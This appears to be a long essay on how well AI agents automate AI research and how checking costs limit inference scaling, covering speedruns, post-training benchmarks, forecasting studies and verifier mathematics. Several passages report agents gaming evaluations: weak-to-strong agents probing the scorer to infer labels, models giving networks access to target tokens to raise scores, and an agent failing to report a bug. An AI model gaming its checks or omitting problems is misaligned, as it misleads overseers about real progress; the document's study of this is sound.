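The results also do not show how Fable 5 compares with people on an equal budget, because Prime Intellect did not estimate the human effort behind the record. Fable 5's run used about 1,670 chip-hours, which would cost between $4,000 and $5,000 at typical rental prices for the slightly older H100, excluding tokens. This is the same order of magnitude as the spending on METR's runs.

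The starting point may explain much of the difference from METR's results. METR's agents began with a program that people, with some help from AI systems, had already improved 77 times. Prime Intellect's agents began with a tuned baseline and knew that a better method existed. In the apple-picking model, an agent gains more when many easy improvements remain. Prime Intellect also cites a test by Intology in which agents had about 2.7 days on one eight-chip machine and recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

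Agents can sometimes beat the human record. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), an earlier study on the same track, Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps when the best human result was 2,990. That took two weeks, during which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 together ran about 10,000 experiments using 14,000 chip-hours. This is consistent with the apple-picking model, in which an agent can improve on human work by finding easy improvements that people have missed.

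None of the 153 later runs produced a fundamentally new method, and most models found similar ideas. The stronger models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after other parts of the program had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. One late retest removed 31 steps.

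This makes it harder to argue that an agent's reach has a fixed limit. A pair of changes may be out of reach for an agent that only has time to test them one at a time, but within reach for an agent with another week. The benefit came from more rounds of testing, and it is unclear whether more reasoning in each round also helped. In a few trials with models such as Fable 5, raising the reasoning setting from high to maximum often gave similar results.

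### Post-training with a ten-hour limit

Post-training turns a model that has only learned to predict text into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this work without being told which methods to use. Each agent received a small pretrained model, a target benchmark, internet access and one H100 chip for ten hours. It had to find or create training data, train the model and submit the result.

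The best agent, which used Opus 4.6, produced models that averaged 23.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. Without any post-training, the models averaged 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the agent's gain may therefore have come from teaching the models how to format an answer.

Agents sometimes beat a model's developers on a narrow target. One agent raised a Google model's score to 89% on a test of using software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google's version also had to be good at many other things, whereas the agent could spend all ten hours on one test.

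Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. After one hour, agents averaged about 10% to 12%. Opus 4.5 levelled off after five hours, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. The team tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before using ten hours.

More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% at medium effort but 17.2% at high effort, which used almost twice as many tokens. The team suspects that more frequent context compaction caused the drop. GPT-5.3 Codex's score rose from 13.8% to 17.8% at high effort, which used 2.8 times as many tokens. Neither difference is conclusive, because the team ran even the leading agents only three times each and scores could vary by several points between runs.

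Researchers have since tested stronger models, but usually with the same limit. *TrainExplorer* (2026), for example, compares agents based on Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 only at ten hours, so it can't show whether they would make better use of a longer run than Opus 4.5 did.

Organizing an agent's work better has raised scores without extra time. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that do this. One tries alternative ways of preparing the data and keeps a shared record of the results. Another divides the work into explicit stages for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. A score at a fixed budget therefore understates what a model could do with better software, and may also understate what it could do with more time.

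### A team of agents on an open problem

Agents achieved their largest lead over human researchers on a problem from AI safety. Future AI systems may be more capable than the people supervising them, so researchers study whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's labels, which are often wrong. They measure success by the fraction of the performance gap recovered. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers 0.5 of the gap.

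In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Opus 4.6 work on this problem in parallel. The agents chose their own experiments, shared findings in a forum and exchanged code. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, which took 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000.

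At the $150 an hour that METR assumed, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800. On roughly equal spending, the agents did far better, and humans showed no sign of overtaking them on this problem within the budget. But the people were adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* also reports that the agents' five days came after the human work, and that they had the code for the human baselines from the start.

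The agents also had the advantage of being able to submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random variations and kept whichever scored best. Some changed their answers one at a time to work out the correct labels from how the score changed. The figure of 0.97 is therefore partly a result of fitting to the test.

Wen and colleagues plotted progress against cumulative hours but tested only teams of nine agents. Their results therefore don't show how much nine agents gained over three, or what 90 would add. They compared two teams, and the one whose agents had each received a different research direction improved faster and finished higher. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own labels, so adding agents to such a team would mostly duplicate work.

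In preliminary tests, the agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and training than when they could organize the work themselves. With more freedom, they often checked an idea with a small experiment before running full training. Results from the structured systems for PostTrainBench seem to suggest the opposite, but those systems differ in how much freedom they leave the agent, and the preliminary tests were small.

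The agents' best method for judging chat responses also worked on mathematics and coding data. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They had tried only one simple way of drawing out the larger model's own judgements, and suspect that it did not draw them out well enough for the method to use.

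## Whether longer reasoning improves research judgement

In nearly all of these tests, people chose the problem, and the agent could see from a score whether an idea had worked. Researchers who set their own direction have neither advantage. They rely on research judgement, which includes choosing a problem, predicting which idea will work, choosing the next experiment and interpreting an ambiguous result.

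Suppose a small team wants to make language models cheaper to train. It could work on the optimizer, the training data or the network design, and it may not know for months whether it chose well. The team picks the optimizer and thinks of 16 changes to it, but it can test only three, so it has to predict which ones will work. One of the three seems to help slightly. The team could now repeat the run, test the change on a larger model or try a fourth idea. It repeats the run and the improvement is half as large, which could mean either that the change helps a little or that the first run was lucky.

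A choice of which research ideas to test is harder to check than a solution to a stated problem, such as a proof that a new optimizer always converges on a certain class of functions. A proof checker can accept or reject each attempt within minutes, and a failed attempt uses only the tokens it took to write. A team that tests the wrong three ideas wastes the compute for three training runs and may never learn that one of the ideas it didn't test was the good one.

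### Deep search on a stated problem

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is the clearest example of what a very large inference budget can do when a computer can check the answer. The 88-hour run settled a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

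OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, but OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose running costs are unknown.

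The same effort solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 agents and up to 880,000 agent-hours. These figures don't give a rate of return on inference compute, because the problems differ and OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of its model partway through.

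The agents needed some judgement to find a long proof, since they had to decide which approaches to develop long before they had a complete argument to check. But OpenAI's staff made many of the larger decisions. They chose the problems, including every open Millennium Prize Problem on the Clay Mathematics Institute's 2000 list, so nobody had to work out whether an answer would matter. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to disprove it, so nobody had to predict whether it was true. After the Euler result, they decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

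Agents can pursue a proof and a disproof at once when both attempts need only tokens. The team with 16 ideas would have to run 16 experiments to hedge in the same way. A very large token budget can therefore make judgement less necessary on a checkable problem without improving the agents' judgement, and the Navier–Stokes result does not show whether agents that think for longer would choose better questions.

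### Predicting which idea will work

Prediction is the easiest kind of judgement to test, because published papers report how competing ideas turned out. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting around a chatbot's safety training. A model read descriptions of both ideas, without their results, and predicted which had done better on more benchmarks. At least one idea in each pair was too recent to be in the main model's training data.

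GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, even with a tool that found and summarized earlier papers. The reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well or slightly better. When the team trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, its accuracy rose to 77%. (An answer counted only if the model gave it with the ideas in either order. A model that flipped a coin each time would score 25%, and one that guessed but stuck to its guess would score 50%.)

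Human experts also found the task hard. Groups of five researchers voted on each of 45 pairs from language processing and were right on 48.9%. The trained system was right on 64.4%, a difference of only seven pairs. On unpublished ideas, the system got 21 of 33 comparisons right, but a consistent guesser would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Wen and colleagues compared models and training methods but did not vary how long a given model reasoned. When they trained GPT-4.1 to write out its own reasoning before each prediction, accuracy was 48%, compared with 77% from training on outcomes alone. They suspect that a model whose predictions are close to chance writes unsound reasoning and so has little to learn from.

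Three studies from 2026 provide a better test, because each varied the reasoning effort of a single model:

- Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gave GPT-5 a similar task with 869 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards.
- Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had models choose between two programs that a research agent had written. The better program was the one that led to the best result after further work, and random choice would score 50%.
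- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had Claude Opus 5 predict the effects of 160 changes to the training of a small language model. They compared its ranking of the changes with the measured results, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

Each study also measured the benefit of giving a model more evidence, or of training one on past outcomes:

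| Study | More reasoning | More evidence or experience |
|---|---|---|
| Mule and colleagues | GPT-5 rose from 57.7% at low effort to 61.1% at high effort | A far smaller model trained on past outcomes scored 77.1% |
| Foster and colleagues | Accuracy rose with effort; GPT-5 scored 64.7% at maximum effort | GPT-5 scored 78.5% with five minutes of pilot experiments |
| Wang and colleagues | Opus 5 rose from 0.61 at the lowest effort to 0.65 at the highest | Opus 5 scored 0.89 at the lowest effort with 320 past results |

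More reasoning helped in all three studies, but the measured gains were small. Wang and colleagues' increase of 0.04 could be partly noise, given only 160 changes. Past results helped about seven times as much. Once Opus 5 had them, extra effort hardly mattered, as it scored 0.90 at high effort and 0.89 at the lowest. Without past results, the choice of model made a much bigger difference than effort did, with scores for 13 models ranging from −0.36 to 0.62.

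Reading past results takes inference compute, so cheaper inference makes them easier to use, but it doesn't do the same for producing them. At the average for that set of experiments, producing 320 results took about 5,700 chip-hours, or $17,000 at the $3 an hour that Wang and colleagues assume. A company that keeps good records will already have many such results, and they don't all have to come from the same model. Across five training setups, using results from the other four raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

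Even modestly accurate predictions can make many experiments unnecessary. Sixteen predictions by Opus 5 cost about $6.30, while a typical experiment in Wang and colleagues' collection cost about $127. Foster and colleagues had a research agent write 15 candidate programs at each step and used a model's reasoning to pick one to run. The agent reached its usual 24-hour score in about 15 hours, excluding the model's reasoning time, which was about 40 minutes in a full 24-hour run.

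### Choosing the next step and interpreting the result

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test of how well models choose the next step in a research session. The company found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude, from January to March 2026, when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed several Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, won 64%.

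These moments favoured the models, because Anthropic had picked them for the researcher's poor choice. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that these rates hold for Mythos Preview and that a share s of all decisions are poor ones. The model then wins

64s + 20(1−s)

per cent of comparisons, which exceeds 50 only if s is above 68%. By this measure, researchers would have to choose badly more than two-thirds of the time before a lab gained by letting the model make every decision.

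The judge could see the results of the researcher's choice but had to guess the results of the model's suggestion, because nobody carried it out. Anthropic also compared different models without varying the reasoning budget within any one model, so the 13-point gain could come from better training, longer reasoning or both.

There is less direct evidence on interpreting ambiguous results, but a calculation shows where reasoning can help. Suppose that, before any measurement, the team's change to its optimizer is equally likely to do nothing or to improve the score by 0.005. Chance gives each measurement a standard deviation of 0.005, about what Wang and colleagues found between repeated runs of most of their small models.

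The first run shows an improvement of 0.005, which raises the probability that the change works from 50% to 62%. The repeat shows 0.0025, exactly halfway between the two possibilities, so the probability stays at 62%. If the team had instead done four runs that averaged 0.005, the probability would be 88%. With nine, it would be 99%.

Longer reasoning could keep a model from hastily treating the first run as proof. But a model that has correctly arrived at 62% can't get to 88% by reasoning about the same two numbers for ten times as long. It would have to draw on other knowledge, such as a reason why this kind of change should fail.

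Models can sometimes predict the result of an experiment before it is run. Wang and colleagues tested a variant of the Muon optimizer on a small model called Nanochat. Similar variants had usually helped other models, so a simple statistical method predicted an improvement of 0.018. But Nanochat already used Muon. Opus 5, without access to past results, predicted that the variant would make the score worse by 0.035, and it made the score worse by 0.036. This is a single example, and most of Opus 5's predictions were less accurate.

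### Choosing what to work on

To find out whether an idea was worth pursuing, someone has to pursue it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas in language processing, 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated them from 1 to 10, both as proposals and as finished projects:

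| | Expected or actual effectiveness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | 6.0 before, 4.1 after | 5.4 before, 3.4 after |
| Human ideas | 4.8 before, 4.8 after | 4.6 before, 4.0 after |

The AI ideas lost significantly more than the human ideas did. The finished human projects also scored higher, but there were so few projects that the difference could be due to chance.

Si and colleagues used one model, now old, and did not vary its inference budget, but their result still suggests a problem with using more compute to generate ideas. Expert reviewers preferred the AI ideas until they saw the results. A company that generated ten times as many ideas and chose those that experts rated highest might get ideas that are better at impressing experts. AI reviewers have their own weaknesses. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work which found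 that AI reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

The AI Scientist is a system that produces its own research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports that one of the system's three submissions to a peer-reviewed workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, scored above the acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, according to *AI Research Automation*, and *AI Scientist Passes Workshop Review* reports that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference.

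People supplied much of the judgement. Wen and colleagues report that the developers chose the three submissions by hand from 256 candidates, because AI judges were often unreliable. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, mentions new scaling results in the *Nature* article. But the workshop trial did not compare inference budgets, so it can't show whether more compute would have led the system to better topics.

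Google's Co-Scientist uses extra inference compute to improve hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) introduced it as a team of agents, based on Gemini 2.0, that propose hypotheses, debate them and revise the best. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* lists three biomedical tests. In two, the system suggested drugs for a type of leukaemia and targets for treating liver fibrosis, and laboratory experiments supported some of its suggestions. In the third, it reached the same explanation of how bacteria share drug-resistance genes that researchers at Imperial College had found but not yet published.

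The bacterial case is the most impressive of the three, because the system could not look up the finished result. But three successes don't give a success rate, and none of these tests compared a small compute budget with a large one. Nature Asia reports that the developers intend a scientist to stay involved throughout.

### The case for transfer and the case for feedback

Some researchers expect reasoning models to develop judgement from the training they already receive. R1-Zero learned to recheck its work and try other approaches through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and both habits are useful to a researcher with a surprising result. If these habits transfer to research, a model should judge research better when it has more tokens to reason with. Anthropic points out that AI systems learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles after failing at first, and suggests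 that research taste could improve in the same way. It also argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Modest taste might be enough for that kind of work.

Mule and colleagues found some evidence that training a model to reason helps its judgement transfer to other fields. They trained one version of a small model to name the winning idea immediately and other versions to reason first. The version that answered immediately scored 77% on language-processing benchmarks, against about 71% for the best versions that reasoned coherently. On benchmarks from other fields, its accuracy fell to 45.7%, while two of the versions trained to reason scored 48% to 49%. Higher reasoning effort raised GPT-5's accuracy by about three points on the benchmarks from other fields, similar to its gain on the language-processing ones.

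The opposing argument is that judgement comes from seeing the outcomes of many ideas, and longer reasoning adds no new observations. A model in training can attempt millions of mathematics problems and learn from every result, but a six-month research programme gives one result, which depends on luck and execution as well as on the original choice. On this account, a model that has rarely seen which programmes succeed will reason from poor intuitions, and reasoning for longer may make it more confident without making it more accurate.

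The evidence on predicting outcomes favours the argument from feedback. Past results, pilot experiments and training on outcomes all improved predictions much more than the extra reasoning that researchers tested. Transfer is still possible, since reasoning did help, and newer models may use it better than GPT-5 did.

AI research can also supply feedback faster than many sciences. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test changes and see which ones speed up their own progress, whereas advances in biology may depend on slower and noisier evidence. Thousands of automated researchers would produce many results on small changes to models, which would help a model learn to predict the effects of further small changes. These results would be less useful for choosing a long research programme, because there are few finished programmes to learn from and they differ from each other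 in many ways.

### An experiment that could decide between them

A better test would keep the model fixed, vary only its inference budget and score its forecasts against results that do not exist yet. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers collect several thousand questions from projects under way at AI companies. A question might be which of two changes will improve a model more, or whether an improvement will survive at ten times the scale.
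2. One model answers every question with 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens, and gives a probability each time. It has the same documents at every budget and can't run experiments.
3. The model answers again at every budget, this time with the company's record of past experiments.
4. When the real experiments finish, the researchers score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores 0.09, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Lower scores are better.

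If forecasts made without the records kept improving up to 10 million tokens, longer reasoning would be giving the model judgement it otherwise lacked. If those forecasts stopped improving at 100,000 tokens, and adding the records improved forecasts at every token budget, the model would mainly lack feedback. The records might also make each extra token more useful, in which case cheaper inference and more experiments would reinforce each other.

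Wang and colleagues ran a small version of this test, comparing the same model at five effort settings, with and without past results. But the experiments had already finished and all used one small model, and an effort setting is not a measured number of tokens.

The test would need about 3,000 questions at each budget to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain like GPT-5's, from 57.7% to 61.1%. It would need fewer if the model answered the same questions at every budget. Small training experiments could supply enough questions.

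Testing whether longer reasoning improves a model's choice of research problems would take too much human labour. The 43 projects in Si and colleagues' study took about 4,400 hours of expert work, even though the planners had chosen ideas that one person could finish in three months. A company could instead have the model choose problems at several reasoning budgets, assign them to equally capable teams of automated researchers and compare the teams' results after a fixed time. The teams would have to be good enough to carry out the projects properly, and someone who didn't know which budget had produced each choice would still have to judge which results mattered.

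## The cost of checking results

A company that can't predict which of its ideas will work has to test them. Cheaper inference gives it more ideas to test, but few of the tests are as cheap and reliable as a proof checker. In AI research, ideas are often checked with a test suite that misses some bugs or a training run whose score varies by chance, and a single training run may cost far more than generating the idea it tests.

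### Verifiers that make mistakes

Three numbers determine how far to trust an attempt that a verifier has accepted. One is the success rate, p, as in repeated sampling. The true-positive rate, t, is the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. An attempt is right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong but accepted with probability (1−p)f. The chance that an accepted attempt is right is therefore

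pt / (pt + (1−p)f)

Suppose 1% of attempts are right (p), and the verifier accepts 95% of right attempts (t) and 5% of wrong ones (f). Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right, and the verifier accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 590 accepted attempts are right, or about 16%.

A million attempts would produce 9,500 right acceptances and 49,500 wrong ones, which is still 16%. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. Extra attempts make it more likely that the verifier will accept something, but they don't make an accepted attempt any more trustworthy. Changing the other numbers can help a great deal:

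| Change | Chance that an accepted attempt is right |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| t rises to 100% | 17% |
| p rises to 10% | 68% |
| f falls to 0.1% | 91% |

If longer reasoning raises p, the chance that an attempt is right, it has an advantage over repeated sampling when the checker sometimes accepts wrong attempts. A proof checker removes this advantage because f, the rate at which it accepts wrong attempts, is zero, so every accepted attempt is right whatever p is.

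Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem on simple programming tasks. Each task had a short set of unit tests, which served as the verifier, and a longer hidden set to check whether accepted programs worked. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. If 80% of a model's accepted programs are correct, then however many attempts it makes, it can never match a stronger model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt. Several models in the experiment could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

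False positives also became more common as the number of attempts grew. This seems to contradict the formula, but the formula describes one problem, and a benchmark mixes easy problems with hard ones. Imagine 1,000 easy problems with p = 50% and 1,000 hard ones with p = 1%. The verifier is the same as before, and the operator stops at the first accepted attempt:

| Attempts allowed per problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right minus wrong |
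|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 485 | 75 | 410 |
| 4 | 925 | 228 | 697 |
| Unlimited | 1,111 | 889 | 222 |

Later attempts go mainly to the hard problems, where most accepted answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the operator should stop after four attempts, even if further attempts are free. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a false positive at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. When the harm was set high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

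These models were from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would solve most of the tasks on the first attempt. But the ceiling applies to any model whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. A false positive can do a lot of harm in research, because other researchers may spend months building on it.

### Combining weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the share of problems with at least one correct attempt minus the share for which the system selects a correct one. In Brown and colleagues' mathematics experiment, these shares were 98.4% and about 41%, a gap of about 57 percentage points.

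One way to narrow it is to use several verifiers. Before any check, the odds that an attempt is right are p to 1−p, or 1 to 99 in the example. An acceptance multiplies these odds by t/f, which is 19, and raises the chance that the attempt is right to 16%. If a second verifier with the same error rates also accepts the attempt, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, the odds rise 19-fold again to 361 to 99, or a 78% chance. Acceptance by a third such verifier would raise the chance to 99%. If the second verifier made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance would stay at 16%.

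Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver on this principle. It combines scores from 33 verifiers, which are either scoring models or language models acting as judges. A plain average of the scores wasted information because some verifiers were much more accurate than others. Weaver instead estimates each verifier's accuracy, mostly from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers agree more often than they would by chance, that suggests both are detecting right answers. The method needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions, but it assumes that the verifiers' mistakes are independent.

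Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that does not reason at length, averaged 87.7% on a set of mathematics and reasoning tests when Weaver chose among its attempts, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Running Weaver's many verifiers takes a lot of compute, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite earlier work in which beating a majority vote took 10 to 128 times as much inference compute per question. They therefore trained a single small model to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of the full system's accuracy and reduced the compute for verification by up to 99.97%.

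Cheaper inference clearly helps with this kind of checking, since the verifiers are models. How well the method would work on research ideas is less clear. Language models trained on similar text may share misconceptions, such as a belief that a fashionable technique always helps, and their agreement would then be weak evidence. Models can also work out the answers to exam questions, but a panel of models that judges an untested training method is predicting the result of an experiment, which may still have to be run to find out whether the panel was right.

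### The luckiest of many results

Many experiments produce a score instead of a pass or a fail, and the score depends partly on chance. The more changes a team tries, the better the best result tends to look, even if none of the changes has any effect. Suppose that chance gives each measurement a standard deviation of 0.005, as in the earlier optimizer example. The best of ten useless changes will appear to improve the score by about 0.008, the best of 100 by 0.013 and the best of 1,000 by 0.016.

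If some changes have real effects, the winner will usually be one of the better ones, but the measurement will still flatter it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and τ the standard deviation of the true effects. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the true effect of the winner is on average its measured effect multiplied by

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When τ is half of σ, this fraction is one-fifth. The best of 100 changes then has a measured effect of about 0.014 but a true effect of about 0.003. With 1,000 changes, the measured effect rises to 0.018 and the true effect to 0.0036, so running ten times as many experiments adds less than 0.001 of real improvement.

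Repeating the measurement helps, because averaging n runs divides the noise by √n. But each candidate needs more runs when there are more candidates. If a team accepts any change whose average improvement exceeds 0.005, and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting any useless ones, it needs three runs for one candidate, 11 runs each for 100 candidates (1,100 in total), and 20 runs each for 10,000 candidates (200,000 in total).

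A team can avoid most of these runs by testing in stages. If it runs all 10,000 candidates once, drops the worse half and repeats, it needs about 20,000 runs. The number of runs still rises in proportion to the number of candidates, though, and the team may drop a good idea after one unlucky run.

### Checks that cost cents

The cost of a single test varies enormously across AI research. The figures below assume $3 per chip-hour, the price Wang and colleagues used for their training experiments. The last row also assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

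| Idea under test | Compute for one test | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A faster kernel (a small program that does one operation on a chip) | Perhaps a minute on one chip | 5 cents |
| A change to a tiny training run | 5 minutes on one chip | 25 cents |
| A pretraining idea, on a small model | 25 minutes on eight chips | $10 |
| A post-training recipe, on a small model | 10 hours on one chip | $30 |
| A pretraining idea, at 1% of the scale of a 10^26-operation run | About 700,000 chip-hours | $2 million |

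A unit test costs even less than timing a kernel, because it often takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor.

The best-known successes of automated search are near the top of the table. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes an evolutionary search system from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores each new version. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

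The search for the faster kernel is an example of careful checking. AlphaEvolve could change only how the kernel divided its work, so the kernel's output stayed correct. The system timed each version on real chips, using half of the input sizes collected from actual use. Novikov and colleagues kept the other half to test whether the speedup held for sizes not used in the search. The search took days, while engineers had previously needed months.

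Checking can take more time than generating. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a paper on a system related to AlphaEvolve, notes that the evaluator often becomes the bottleneck, with one version of AlphaEvolve allowing each program up to 1,000 seconds. AlphaEvolve saves time by giving each program a small test first and giving only promising ones harder tests. In Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the first stage checks a program's structure without running its main code.

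Better models can also make compute-intensive checks practical. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small models and needed millions of attempts, so each check had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs only thousands of attempts, so it can spend around 100 compute-hours checking a single one. Making more attempts with the small models could not have made such long checks practical.

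Designing a check takes work beyond running it. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), most of the mathematical experiments took hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied how experts use the system, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring to get valid solutions. *AlphaEvolve* also excludes any problem that requires experiments by hand.

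Autoresearch, a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, applies a similar loop to training a small language model. Karpathy (2026) describes an agent that edits the training code, trains for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the score improves. O'Reilly reports that in Karpathy's own run, the agent tried 700 changes and found 20 improvements. At the prices in the table, those experiments would have cost about $175.

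Only 3% of the changes helped, so a verifier with a 5% false-positive rate would have accepted more useless changes than useful ones. Karpathy got better evidence than the five-minute scores by applying the changes to a model with twice as many layers. They cut the time needed to train it to the standard of GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*.

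Without a second test of this kind, luck is easy to mistake for progress. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure started, a reader noticed that one of the improvements in Karpathy's published chart was a change of the random seed from 42 to 137, which only affects which random numbers the program uses. O'Reilly's writer had a different problem when the agent spent four hours of an overnight run on a bug that another tool had introduced, and the agent never reported it.

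*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a method that gets more out of each check by training the model on the result. TTT-Discover has the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b make 512 attempts at one problem, then adjusts the model's weights to make the highest-scoring attempts more likely. It repeats this 50 times. The 25,600 attempts cost about $500, or two cents each, not counting the cost of running the kernels.

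In one kernel competition, the method produced a program that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, while the best human entry took 1,371. When the same model made 25,600 independent attempts, the fastest resulting program took 5,390. Both approaches used the same number of checks, so the difference came from how the model used the results.

In a second competition, the team had to choose its final kernel by timing candidates on a single AMD chip. When the team tested the kernels on three machines with that type of chip, a different kernel was fastest on each, and none was significantly faster than the best human entry. TTT-Discover also needs a score that can rise gradually, because its model, like R1-Zero, learns nothing from a batch of attempts that all fail.

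### Checks that require training a model

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, ran a similar search over ideas for training language models. A model proposed a batch of ideas in words, a model turned each into code, and a cluster of chips ran the experiments. The prompt for the next round included the results, with instructions to combine the best ideas and also to propose completely new ones.

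For pretraining, testing each idea took eight chips for 25 minutes. Ten rounds of 80 ideas would therefore take about 2,700 chip-hours, or $8,000 at $3 an hour. A search as long as TTT-Discover's, with 25,600 attempts, would cost over $250,000 for experiments alone.

The search cut the time to train a small model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human program took 2.1 minutes. On a post-training task, the search raised a small model's mathematics score from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's 68.8% in a Stanford course. Learning from earlier results worked better than generating the same number of independent ideas. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on. Results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early, so more rounds would have improved them little.

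These experiments also had false positives and false negatives. During development, models several times changed the network to give it access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. This raised the score without improving the model, and the team had to rewrite the evaluation to prevent it. Good ideas could also fail because of bad code. When Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own post-training ideas, 84% ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented them.

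The false negatives mattered most when the team used the results to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. Ideas from longer reasoning were more likely to fail to run, probably because they were more complicated, and a failed run scored zero, so the model learned to reason less. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. The average idea improved, but the best did not. An unreliable test can therefore train a model to avoid the longer reasoning that cheaper inference was supposed to allow.

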